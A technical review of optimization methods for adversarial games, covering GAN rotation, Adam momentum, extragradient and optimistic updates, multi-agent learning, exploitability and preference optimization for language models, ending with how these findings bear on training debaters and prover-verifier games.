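### Damping from a penalty

In the xy game, a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ on the second player alone is enough to make simultaneous gradient steps converge, provided that η is below c. The eigenvalues explain why. The penalty changes them from ±i to

$$\frac{c}{2}\pm i\sqrt{1-\frac{c^2}{4}}$$

for c below 2. Both eigenvalues gain a positive real part, because the rotation keeps carrying the first player's error over to the second, where the penalty reduces it. A GAN with a suitable penalty on its discriminator may therefore have little circling left for an optimizer to remove.

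Damping the generator also works. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards an EMA of its own weights. The paper analyses the Dirac-GAN, which has one weight per player and behaves like the xy game near its equilibrium. In continuous time, any positive penalty makes the Dirac-GAN converge instead of oscillating forever, without moving the equilibrium.

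### How Adam behaves on a cycle

Adam also changes the motion, though less reliably than a penalty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Adam on Cycles*, McWilliams and Gemp (2019) ran Adam on the xy game for 100,000 steps with beta2 at 0.999. It settled into a closed orbit, neither reaching the equilibrium nor spiralling away indefinitely, and the orbit was larger for higher values of beta1.

Adam does not simply spiral outward because it divides each player's step by the recent size of that player's gradients. Suppose x and y are both positive, so that x is falling towards zero and y is rising away from it. The gradient for x equals y, which has been growing, so it exceeds its recent average and Adam enlarges x's step. The gradient for y equals x, which has been shrinking, so Adam reduces y's step. Both changes turn the path inward. Just after the players cross an axis, the averages still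 contain gradients from the previous quarter-turn, and the effect weakens or reverses. The effect also fails close to the equilibrium, because Adam's steps have a roughly constant length and so its averages cover too much of a turn when the circle is small.

A beta1 of zero thus suits the xy game, but it did not suit the GAN that McWilliams and Gemp trained. They used a DCGAN with the modified original loss on CIFAR-10 and averaged five runs. With batches of 128 images, values from 0.5 to 0.7 gave the best FIDs, and 0.1 did poorly. With batches of 64, whose gradients are noisier, 0.8 did as well as the best. McWilliams and Gemp suggest that momentum helps by averaging out noise and by speeding up the non-cyclical part of the motion. If so, these benefits outweighed any harm from circling in that network.

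### Step length and rare large gradients

Two further studies suggest that plain gradient steps fail mainly because of their size. Jelassi and colleagues split each Adam step, with beta1 set to zero, into a length and a direction, then combined Adam's length with the plain gradient's direction and vice versa.

Steps that combined Adam's length with the ordinary gradient's direction matched Adam's performance on a WGAN-GP ResNet and on StyleGAN2, each on two datasets. The WGAN-GP runs diverged when steps used the ordinary gradient's length and Adam's direction. Ordinary gradient steps gave FIDs about four times as high as Adam's on WGAN-GP. Steps of constant length did slightly better on WGAN-GP than steps with Adam's varying length, but they could not match Adam on StyleGAN2.

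Their explanation is that plain gradients let one network learn much faster than the other. They proved this for a small GAN whose data consist of two similar patterns. With plain steps, the discriminator first learns one pattern and then a blend of both, while the generator barely moves. The generator ends up copying the blend, a failure that does not involve circling. Steps of fixed length keep the networks learning at a similar pace, so the generator can learn each pattern while the discriminator is focused on it.

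The result also casts doubt on the inward turn that McWilliams and Gemp describe, because that turn depends on Adam changing the direction of the step. But it doesn't rule the turn out. In the xy game, each player has only one weight, so combining Adam's step lengths with plain gradient directions gives Adam itself. In a larger network, a similar turn could come from different step lengths for the two players or for different layers.

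Gorbunov and colleagues measured how often gradients are unusually noisy. They fixed the weights of a newly initialized WGAN-GP, drew 1,000 batches and recorded how far each batch's gradient was from the average. By their measure, about 0.6% of the generator's batches and 0.2% of the discriminator's were extreme outliers, compared with roughly one in a million for a normal distribution.

A single such gradient can undo many ordinary steps. With simultaneous steps, clipping the gradients lowered the best FID on CIFAR-10 from 67.4 to 19.7. Clipping leaves ordinary gradients unchanged, so it cannot redirect them toward the equilibrium, yet it closed most of the gap between plain steps and the Adam results in other studies of similar networks. Adding an extragradient step to clipping made the score worse. These experiments suggest that for WGAN-GP, controlling step size matters far more than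 correcting rotation.

### Momentum below zero

If rotation does matter, negative momentum should help. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues compare it to friction. They proved that, on bilinear games, gradient steps with negative momentum converge if the players alternate. Simultaneous steps fail to converge with any momentum, as do alternating steps with zero or positive momentum. For other games, they showed that negative momentum can speed up convergence near a stable point when the eigenvalues have large imaginary parts. They also reported benefits in GANs with the original generator loss, which is notoriously hard to train. They began from the observation that GAN builders had steadily lowered momentum, which later reached zero in BigGAN and StyleGAN2.

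*Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, by Feng, Ou and Wang, extends this work to Adam. It replaces Adam's separate steps with a differential equation that tracks them to within an error of order h³ per step, where h is the learning rate. Very close to an equilibrium, gradients are small compared with √ε, where ε is the constant in Adam's denominator (inside the square root in this version). Adam then acts like gradient steps with momentum. If J has a single pair of eigenvalues a ± ib, simultaneous Adam converges there only if

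$$h<\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\frac{2(1-\beta_1^2)\,a}{(1-\beta_1)^2a^2+(1+\beta_1)^2b^2}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 1, the learning rate limit is 0.07√ε at a beta1 of 0.5, 0.20√ε at 0 and 0.55√ε at −0.5. Stronger rotation therefore favours lower momentum, the opposite of the usual advice for minimisation. In bilinear games a is zero, so no learning rate works. This result is consistent with McWilliams and Gemp's closed orbits, because the players can move away from the equilibrium and still settle at some distance from it.

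Real gradients are usually much larger than √ε, so the argument needs a second part. Away from equilibrium, the differential equation contains a term that changes the size of the gradients. Its strength depends on

$$K=\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}$$

If the interaction between the players dominates the game, a lower K steers training towards regions with smaller gradients. A lower beta1 or a higher beta2 reduces K. Feng and colleagues tested this prediction on GANs based on the WGAN-GP set-up, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 64. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. These are the final Inception scores with beta2 at 0.9:

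| Network and data | beta1 = 0.5 | beta1 = 0 | beta1 = −0.3 | beta1 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 ± 0.12 | 7.02 ± 0.28 | 7.09 ± 0.36 | 7.00 ± 0.31 |
| ResNet, STL-10 | 4.45 ± 0.19 | 6.45 ± 0.29 | 7.18 ± 0.46 | 6.88 ± 0.31 |
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 ± 0.14 | 6.80 ± 0.20 | 7.01 ± 0.18 | 6.76 ± 0.20 |
| Plain convolutional, STL-10 | 6.78 ± 0.29 | 7.59 ± 0.35 | 7.79 ± 0.41 | 7.52 ± 0.32 |

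Removing momentum helped greatly on all four. Making it negative added little, and none of these extra gains exceeds the sum of the two spreads. Gradients were also smaller at lower values of beta1. In another 25 runs that varied beta1 and beta2 together, low beta1 and high beta2 again gave smaller gradients and better FIDs.

The fixed learning rate favours low momentum, because the theory predicts that high momentum needs smaller steps. The formula for K also gets the relative sizes of the effects wrong. Raising beta1 from 0 to 0.5 increases K by 2, while lowering beta2 from 0.9 to 0.3 increases it by about 17. On the plain convolutional network with CIFAR-10, the first change lowered the Inception score by 1.86 points and the second by only 0.73.

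Rotation does not predict which GANs prefer low momentum. McWilliams and Gemp's DCGAN, which used the original GAN loss, did best with momentum (beta1) of 0.5 to 0.7, while the WGAN-GP networks did best at or below zero. Rotation would predict the opposite, because Berard and colleagues found eigenvalues closer to pure rotation with the original loss than with WGAN-GP. The studies differed in other ways, but they suggest that something besides rotation determines the best momentum.

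### Optimistic Adam against negative momentum

Feng and colleagues also compared Adam with the optimistic method of Daskalakis and colleagues, using a Self-Attention GAN on CelebA and a convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10. The optimistic method had better FIDs than Adam with a zero or positive beta1, but it did not beat Adam with a negative beta1.

How to interpret this depends on the β₁ used in optimistic Adam. If Adam's denominators stay constant, each step is a weighted sum of past gradients, and the weights determine the average age of those gradients in steps. This average age is β₁/(1 − β₁) for Adam and one less for optimistic Adam. A negative value means that the step extrapolates towards the next gradient. In the xy game, each small simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 + η²(1 + 2A), where A is the average age, and each small alternating step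 multiplies it by about 1 + 2η²A. The table gives these factors for an effective step size η of 0.1.

| Optimizer | beta1 | Average age | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.5 | 1 | 1.028 | 1.019 |
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| Adam | −0.5 | −1/3 | 1.003 | 0.993 |
| Optimistic Adam | 0.5 | 0 | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| Optimistic Adam | 0 | −1 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

If the comparison ran optimistic Adam with a beta1 of 0.5, as its inventors did, the method was close to Adam without momentum. Its loss to negative momentum would then be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about optimism, though its win over Adam with a beta1 of 0 would still need another explanation, such as the changing denominators. If the comparison used a beta1 of 0, optimistic Adam had the strongest correction for rotation of any method in the table, and its failure to beat negative momentum would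 be evidence that rotation was not the main problem.

Negative momentum needs no new optimizer and no extra memory, so it makes sense to try Adam with beta1 at 0 and at slightly negative values before trying optimistic Adam.

### The case that rotation still matters

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argue that training fails because gradient steps follow the rotation too crudely. They show that with infinitely small steps, a GAN near a suitable equilibrium converges at a speed that does not depend on how fast it rotates. They consider the xy game a misleading model because part of a real discriminator's loss depends only on real images. That part can add a pull toward the equilibrium, as the penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ does.

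Their example is the xy game with that penalty, with c = 0.1 and step size 0.2. Plain gradient steps diverge because the step size exceeds c, and the squared distance grows about 50-fold over 200 steps. Heun's method, a standard way of solving differential equations, computes a trial point like the extragradient method, but then moves by the average of the starting and trial gradients. It converges, reducing the squared distance to about 2% of its initial value, almost exactly as in continuous time.

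Qin and colleagues describe the extragradient method as an approximation to such solvers, but it adds a pull toward the equilibrium that the true motion lacks. In this example, each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 0.941, compared with 0.980 for Heun's method. In the pure xy game, extragradient steps converge, while Heun's method drifts very slowly outward.

"Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations" reports training GANs without Adam, using Heun's method and a more accurate solver that uses four gradients per step. The method outperformed several strong baselines on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even the four-gradient solver took less than twice as long as standard training. This is the best evidence that following the continuous training dynamics more accurately helps real networks.

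But the method also needed a penalty on the size of the generator's gradients, which could otherwise explode when the discriminator easily detected the fakes. On a small problem with Gaussian clusters, plain steps also succeeded with this penalty, though they converged more slowly. Qin and colleagues' success was therefore partly due to controlling large gradients, as was Gorbunov and colleagues'.

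Other evidence suggests that some runs rotate. On the two Gaussian clusters, Berard and colleagues found that plain gradient steps never settled, while extragradient steps brought the gradients close to zero. The plain gradient steps used the full dataset, so small batches could not have caused the failure. Foglia and colleagues estimated the Jacobian during GAN training and interpreted the result as lightly damped rotation. Image scores that jumped whenever Lookahead moved the weights back are also consistent with rotation.

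### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would measure rotation and try to remove it in the same GAN. Berard and colleagues did only the first, and the researchers who tested new optimizers did only the second. The experiment would start from a checkpoint of a well-tuned run with Adam at a beta1 of 0, and compute the eigenvalues after applying Adam's division to the gradients. Circling would appear as a pair of directions in which the weights oscillate a quarter-turn out of step, with a period of about 2π/(ηb) updates, where η is the learning rate and b is the size of the eigenvalues' imaginary part.

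The run would then split into two branches with the same learning rates and beta1 at 0, one continuing with Adam and the other switching to optimistic Adam. If the oscillation shrinks in the optimistic branch and that branch reaches a better FID than an EMA of the Adam branch, circling was limiting the network. If the oscillation shrinks but the FID does not improve, the circling was real but harmless.

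## Results outside image generation

Outside image generation, extragradient steps have a mixed record. They did worse than plain gradient steps in domain adaptation, made little difference to small game-playing agents, and beat the closest baseline in a language-model experiment. Changes to the loss often mattered more than the use of extragradient steps, as they did in GANs.

### Fooling a domain classifier

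A classifier trained on one kind of data often does badly on another. In domain adaptation, developers have labels for a source dataset, such as the MNIST digits, but not for the target dataset, such as USPS, which contains digits from American mail. The usual adversarial solution trains three networks. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label classifier uses those numbers to predict the digit, and a domain classifier uses them to predict which dataset the image came from. The feature extractor is trained to make the label classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. If this works, the two datasets produce similar lists of numbers, and the label classifier can recognize digits from both.

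In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed the method as a three-player game. In its simplest form, the label classifier minimises its error ℓ on the source data, the domain classifier maximises a measure d of how well it separates source from target data, and the feature extractor minimises ℓ + λd. The game is partly cooperative because the label classifier and feature extractor both try to reduce ℓ.

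They trained small networks to transfer from MNIST to USPS, searching a grid of learning rates and other settings for each optimizer. These are the best accuracies:

| Optimizer | Gradients per update, per network | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 2 | 86.7% |
| Gradient descent | 1 | 90.0% |
| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Heun's method | 2 | 95.3% |
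| Four-gradient solver | 4 | 95.9% |

Extragradient came last despite using twice as many gradients per update as gradient descent. It failed to train at any learning rate above 0.006. Heun's method, which Qin and colleagues had used on GANs, approximates the path the players would take under continuous-time gradient descent, without steering them toward the equilibrium.

The cooperative part of the game may explain the difference. In a direction with no rotation and a pull of strength a, an extragradient step multiplies the distance from the solution by

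$$1-\eta a+\eta^2a^2$$

On a quadratic loss with curvature a, extragradient converges only if the learning rate η is below 1/a, whereas gradient descent and Heun's method both converge for η up to 2/a. Extragradient therefore halves the usable learning rate wherever curvature sets the limit. The benefit of momentum also suggests that training behaves more like ordinary minimisation than like the xy game, because momentum speeds up minimisation but worsens the circling in that game.

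The digit results come from one random seed per setting. The gap between extragradient and gradient descent is about 66 of the 2,007 test images. That is more than the choice of test images would explain, but another seed might change it. Acuna and colleagues also chose the settings by accuracy on the target data, as is usual in this field, although a real user would have no labels for that data.

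On VisDA, where a network learns from computer-generated pictures and has to classify real photographs, Heun's method reached 73.8 ± 0.3% accuracy, compared with 71.7 ± 0.7% for carefully tuned gradient descent with momentum. With a newer adversarial loss, Heun's method reached 76.4% after 10,500 iterations, while the baseline reached 72.9% after 29,500. Each iteration of Heun's method took about 1.9 times as long, but the total time was still about a third less. On Amazon product reviews, it raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 78.1%, but the baseline figure came from an earlier paper and the new runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

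In experiments by Acuna and colleagues, Adam was the least stable of the standard optimizers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. This instability may be why practitioners in this field often prefer gradient descent with momentum. The experiments did not include extra-Adam or optimistic Adam, so the results count against the plain extragradient step but do not show how it would perform with Adam's rescaling.

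### Agents that learn against each other

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and as each one learns, the conditions change for the others. Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the optimizer in two standard algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3. Both algorithms give each agent an actor network, which chooses actions, and at least one critic network, which estimates how well those actions will turn out. They compared the Adam baseline with an extragradient step, with Lookahead, and with the two combined. Lookahead periodically moves the weights of all the networks part of the way back to saved values.

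One of their test games, matching pennies, is the xy game in disguise. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected winnings are

$$4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. Rock-paper-scissors has the same cyclical structure, but with three actions. Since the equilibria of both games are known, Sidahmed and Chavdarova could measure how far the agents' choices were from equilibrium.

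Over 60,000 episodes, the agents that used Adam alone eventually moved away from equilibrium in both games, while those with Lookahead stayed close to it. On rock-paper-scissors, the extragradient step did only slightly better than Adam, although it required twice as many gradient computations. The paper attributes this to the small correction that each extragradient step makes. Momentum may be another reason. The listed Adam settings include a beta1 of 0.9, at which extra-Adam spirals outward in the xy game. If the extragradient runs also used this value, they were a poor test of the method.

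Results from larger games are harder to read. In one, an adversary tries to reach a target whose location two cooperating agents know and try to hide. Sidahmed and Chavdarova take a win rate of 0.5 for the adversary as the sign of equilibrium:

| Optimizer | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adam | 0.45 ± 0.16 |
| Extragradient | 0.56 ± 0.27 |
| Lookahead | 0.53 ± 0.11 |
| Lookahead and extragradient | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

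The differences between methods are much smaller than the spreads, so no method is clearly best on this game. An average near 0.5 can also come from lopsided runs. The extragradient runs had the largest spread, which means one side or the other often dominated.

Lookahead produced the clearest gain in the larger games. When Sidahmed and Chavdarova matched agents from different runs, adversaries trained with Lookahead scored 7.41 ± 1.75 against opponents trained with Adam, compared with 2.99 ± 1.73 for adversaries trained with Adam. Lookahead had also done well on GANs.

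Agents' rewards can stabilize even when they play poorly. In rock-paper-scissors, some of the agents trained with Adam ended up choosing the same few actions and tying repeatedly. Their average reward levelled off at zero, as it would at equilibrium, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could have beaten them easily.

### What a best-responding opponent could win

Exploitability measures that weakness directly. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected winnings when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a zero-sum game,

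$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big)$$

This is the average amount a perfect opponent would win against these policies if it knew them and played each side half the time. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both players always choose rock, the exploitability is 1, even though they tie every game against each other.

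In matching pennies, two players who circle the equilibrium at a distance r average zero winnings over each lap, but their exploitability never falls below r. Exploitability falls as training brings the players closer to equilibrium, whereas FID can improve for many other reasons. A GAN has no comparable measure that is easy to compute, because finding the best response would mean fully training another network.

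Exploitability is also hard to compute in large games. Researchers often train a new opponent and report its winnings, but this gives only a lower limit on exploitability because a better opponent might win more. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides software that computes exploitability exactly for five games, generally in 30 to 90 seconds. The games are a version of liar's dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see their opponent's moves. Each has between 6 and 27 million information states, the situations that a player can tell apart.

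### A magnet in place of a second gradient

Hidden information makes rotation a serious problem, because players must randomise to avoid being predictable and the best mixture depends on the opponent's. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which deals with rotation without a look-ahead step. At each situation in the game, it chooses the next policy by

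$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The middle term pulls it towards a fixed policy ρ, the magnet, which is often the policy that plays every action equally often.

For plain weights, with the magnet at zero, the rule becomes

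$$\omega_{t+1}=\frac{\omega_t-\eta F(\omega_t)}{1+\eta\alpha}$$

In the xy game, an MMD step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + η²)/(1 + ηα)². If α equals η, the factor is 1/(1 + η²), the same as for the implicit step that extragradient approximates. MMD uses one gradient per player per step, while extragradient uses two.

The example favours MMD, however, because it puts the magnet at the equilibrium. With the magnet at (1, 0) and α = 0.1, the players settle at about (0.01, 0.10), roughly 0.1 from the equilibrium. In general, MMD with a fixed magnet converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses MMD as one of its two optimizers, notes that exploitability therefore stays above zero, and that no known theorem guarantees convergence when the magnet changes or its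 pull weakens during training. In small poker and dice games, exploitability did fall when Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull or moved the magnet.

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) counts as a change to the loss, because Sokota and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to ordinary mirror descent, with a different step size, on a loss that includes the magnet term, which pulls the strategy toward a reference strategy. They also tested MMD against one extragradient and one optimistic method on four small games taken from positions in the strategy game Diplomacy. All three methods included regularization and converged exponentially fast, so with regularization, a look-ahead step was not necessary for convergence in these games.

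### Tuned policy gradients

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks with MMD on phantom tic-tac-toe and a hidden version of Hex. They compared it with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that raises the probability of successful actions while limiting the size of each change. An opponent trained to exploit the finished policies won much less against MMD than against PPO. PPO also did not reliably improve with more training. However, they tuned MMD's pull and step size but left PPO at its library defaults.

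Rudolph and colleagues, who include Sokota, then tuned PPO as carefully as six other algorithms and compared all seven on their five games. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each, then ran the best five with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs each lasted 10 million steps and used Adam. PPO, MMD and a third policy gradient method reached roughly the same exploitability. The four algorithms with more elaborate game-theoretic designs did not outperform them.

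A weak entropy bonus had probably held PPO back. This term in the loss rewards randomness and acts much like a uniform magnet. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. One algorithm's apparent advantage over another had mostly come from the strength of a regularization term.

Four of the five games are similar. Rudolph and colleagues had also expected this result before they tuned the competing methods. None of the seven algorithms used an optimistic or extragradient step, so the study does not show whether one would have improved PPO further.

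Their software does include optimistic versions of another method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which stores a strategy for every information state instead of using a neural network. CFR records how much better each action would have done in the past, called its regret, and favours actions with higher regret. The optimistic version counts the latest gradient a second time as a forecast of the next. CFR+ does not let regrets fall below zero, and discounted CFR gives older regrets less weight. The table shows exploitability after 512 iterations, in thousandths, first without optimism and then with it.

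| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark Hex | 29.6 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 1.0 → 19.3 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 10.8 → 1.2 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 0.4 → 15.7 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 16.2 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.4 → 4.0 |

These calculations are exact, so random seeds and small batches do not affect them. Optimism made plain CFR between 9 and 25 times less exploitable, made little consistent difference to CFR+, and made discounted CFR between 11 and 39 times more exploitable. The best method was optimistic in only one of the three games. Even with perfect gradients and a direct measure of convergence, the benefit of optimism depends on the algorithm it is added to, and here it was greatest for the weakest baseline.

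### Preferences as a game

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. The usual method assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the answer with the higher score tends to win. Group preferences can violate this assumption. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

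One alternative treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and the payoff J(π, π′) is the probability that raters prefer π's answer. Because the game is symmetric, both players have the same equilibrium policy, and no other model can beat it more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Researchers usually train a single model against itself. They measure its distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability.

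The simplest training rule is online mirror descent, which makes each answer y more likely according to its win rate r_t(y) against the current model:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,r_t(y)}$$

The method's guarantee covers the average of all the models produced during training, but not the last one. Averaging here would mean keeping every past model and choosing one at random for each answer, which is impractical. Developers can add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

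### An optimistic update for preferences

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, used the previous round's win rates as a forecast of the next. Combining their two steps into one gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,(2r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y))}$$

This applies the same optimistic formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. It improves the guarantee on the duality gap after T rounds from order 1/√T to order 1/T. Both guarantees hold only for the average model, but the experiments use the last model.

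Their method, ONPO, builds the optimism into the loss, so it works with any optimizer and is not a version of optimistic Adam. In each round, the model generates eight answers per prompt, a preference model picks a winner and a loser, and ordinary training then minimises a loss that encodes the update. The closest baseline is INPO, which uses mirror descent without the forecast. The first two score columns are win rates against a fixed set of reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last is a rating out of 10.

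| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 7.46 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 7.68 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | INPO | 44.2% | 37.0% | 8.28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | ONPO | 48.6% | 36.4% | 8.40 |

The results have no error bars, but the number of prompts gives a rough idea of the noise. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the difference between two independent win rates near 40% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gain is about three standard errors on Mistral and 1.8 on Llama. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the gain on Mistral is about 1.6 standard errors, and on Llama ONPO scored slightly lower. Since both methods answered the same prompts, the true standard errors are probably smaller. The variation between training runs is unknown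 and could be larger.

Even the clear gain on Mistral may not come from optimism. INPO penalises distance from a reference model and ONPO does not, so the two methods solve different games. ONPO also fits the model twice per round to the same comparisons, which roughly doubles the training computation. Its forecast moves the output one step further from the starting model than mirror descent with the same η would, so after the first round it has moved twice as far. Step size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues varied η over a threefold range on Mistral and ONPO beat the best baseline throughout. A baseline with ONPO's loss and two fits per round but no forecast would show whether the forecast causes the gain.

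### An extragradient update for preferences

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, came closer to isolating the update. Let θ hold the logarithm of each answer's probability, up to a constant, and let Pπ be the list of every answer's win rate against model π. EGPO takes a trial step against the current model and then a real step against the trial model π′:

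$$\theta'=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta P\pi_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta P\pi'$$

With exact win rates and a small enough step size, the last model converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game, and its error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. With noisy win rates, it converges at the same rate to within an error that depends on the noise.

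In a neural network, each of these steps becomes one gradient step on an existing loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which fits differences in log-probability to differences in win rate. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) showed that minimising this loss on a model's own answers amounts to finding the equilibrium through self-play. The real step computes the gradient at the starting weights and uses the trial model only as the opponent, as does the extragradient variant in the Lookahead papers.

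Zhou and colleagues first tested EGPO on small games where they could compute the duality gap of the regularized game. Its advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well. We would expect this from the xy game, because a strong enough penalty supplies the inward pull that mirror descent lacks.

They then trained a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters for ten epochs on prompts about safety. A second Gemma model served as the rater in both training and testing, so the test directly measures how well each method optimises its target, but not what people would prefer. The ranges below cover the two checkpoints from each method that did best against the reference model.

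| Method | Win rate against the reference model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | |
| Online mirror descent, IPO loss | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD, IPO loss | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |

The comparison with online mirror descent is the closest to a matched test of the extragradient step. EGPO's win rate is about seven points above an even split, far more than the differences between checkpoints. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, and Zhou and colleagues say that EGPO uses two iterations for each update. If each of those iterations used its own batch, the methods also computed about the same number of gradients. But checkpoints from one run resemble each other, and Zhou and colleagues report no spread between runs for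 the win rates, so it is unclear how often the result would repeat.

The extragradient step raised mirror descent's win rate by about five points. Changing the loss had a much larger effect. Nash-MD is an older method that plays against a blend of the current and reference models. Its win rate against the reference model rose from about 55% to 73% when it was rewritten with the IPO loss, though the two versions also came from different code. In direct comparison, magnetic preference optimization, a relative of MMD, came within about two points of an even split with EGPO, which is no more than the differences among the checkpoints.

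Neither language-model study reports how exploitable its final models are, and the five-point gain could reflect faster progress towards good answers rather than less circling. A researcher could measure exploitability by training a second model to beat each final model. No opponent can win more than half the time against the equilibrium of the original game, so if a method reaches that equilibrium, the second model's win rate should be close to 50%.

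## What the record suggests for training debaters and provers together

Debate and prover-verifier games are proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Both train models against each other, so both could in principle circle as the xy game does. The main studies, from 2021 to 2026, report no runs with an optimistic or extragradient update, and most of the failures they describe do not look like circling.

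### Judges and verifiers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers to a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should hear about flaws it would have missed alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

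A prover-verifier game has one persuader and one checker. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced it with these losses:

$$L_{\text{verifier}}=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y\,|\,x,z)], \qquad L_{\text{prover}}=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y'\,|\,x,z)]$$

Here x is a problem, z is the prover's message, y is the true answer, y′ is the answer the prover must defend (usually "yes"), and p_v is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer. The players cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

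A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign but can examine only part of the image. The trained prover sends the location of the plus. If there is none, it sends the location of the most plausible patch, and the verifier looks there and rejects the claim.

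Soundness must hold against every prover, including those nobody has trained yet, so it matters whether joint training converges. If training cycles instead, the verifier might learn to reject the prover's newest trick while forgetting how to reject an older one, and a developer who stopped training would be left with whatever weakness the verifier had at that moment.

### From alternating Adam to training in rounds

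Anil and colleagues came closest to ordinary GAN training. Gradients could pass from the verifier through the message to the prover, as they pass from a discriminator through an image to a generator. They used Adam with alternating updates. To justify this, they cited work that two of them had coauthored, which found that alternating gradient steps do about as well as more sophisticated algorithms in adversarial games. They suspected that advances in GAN optimization could help, but left this to future work. They used PyTorch's default settings, including a beta1 of 0.9, a value many GAN builders had already stopped using. The verifier's performance on the plus-sign task fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four random seeds.

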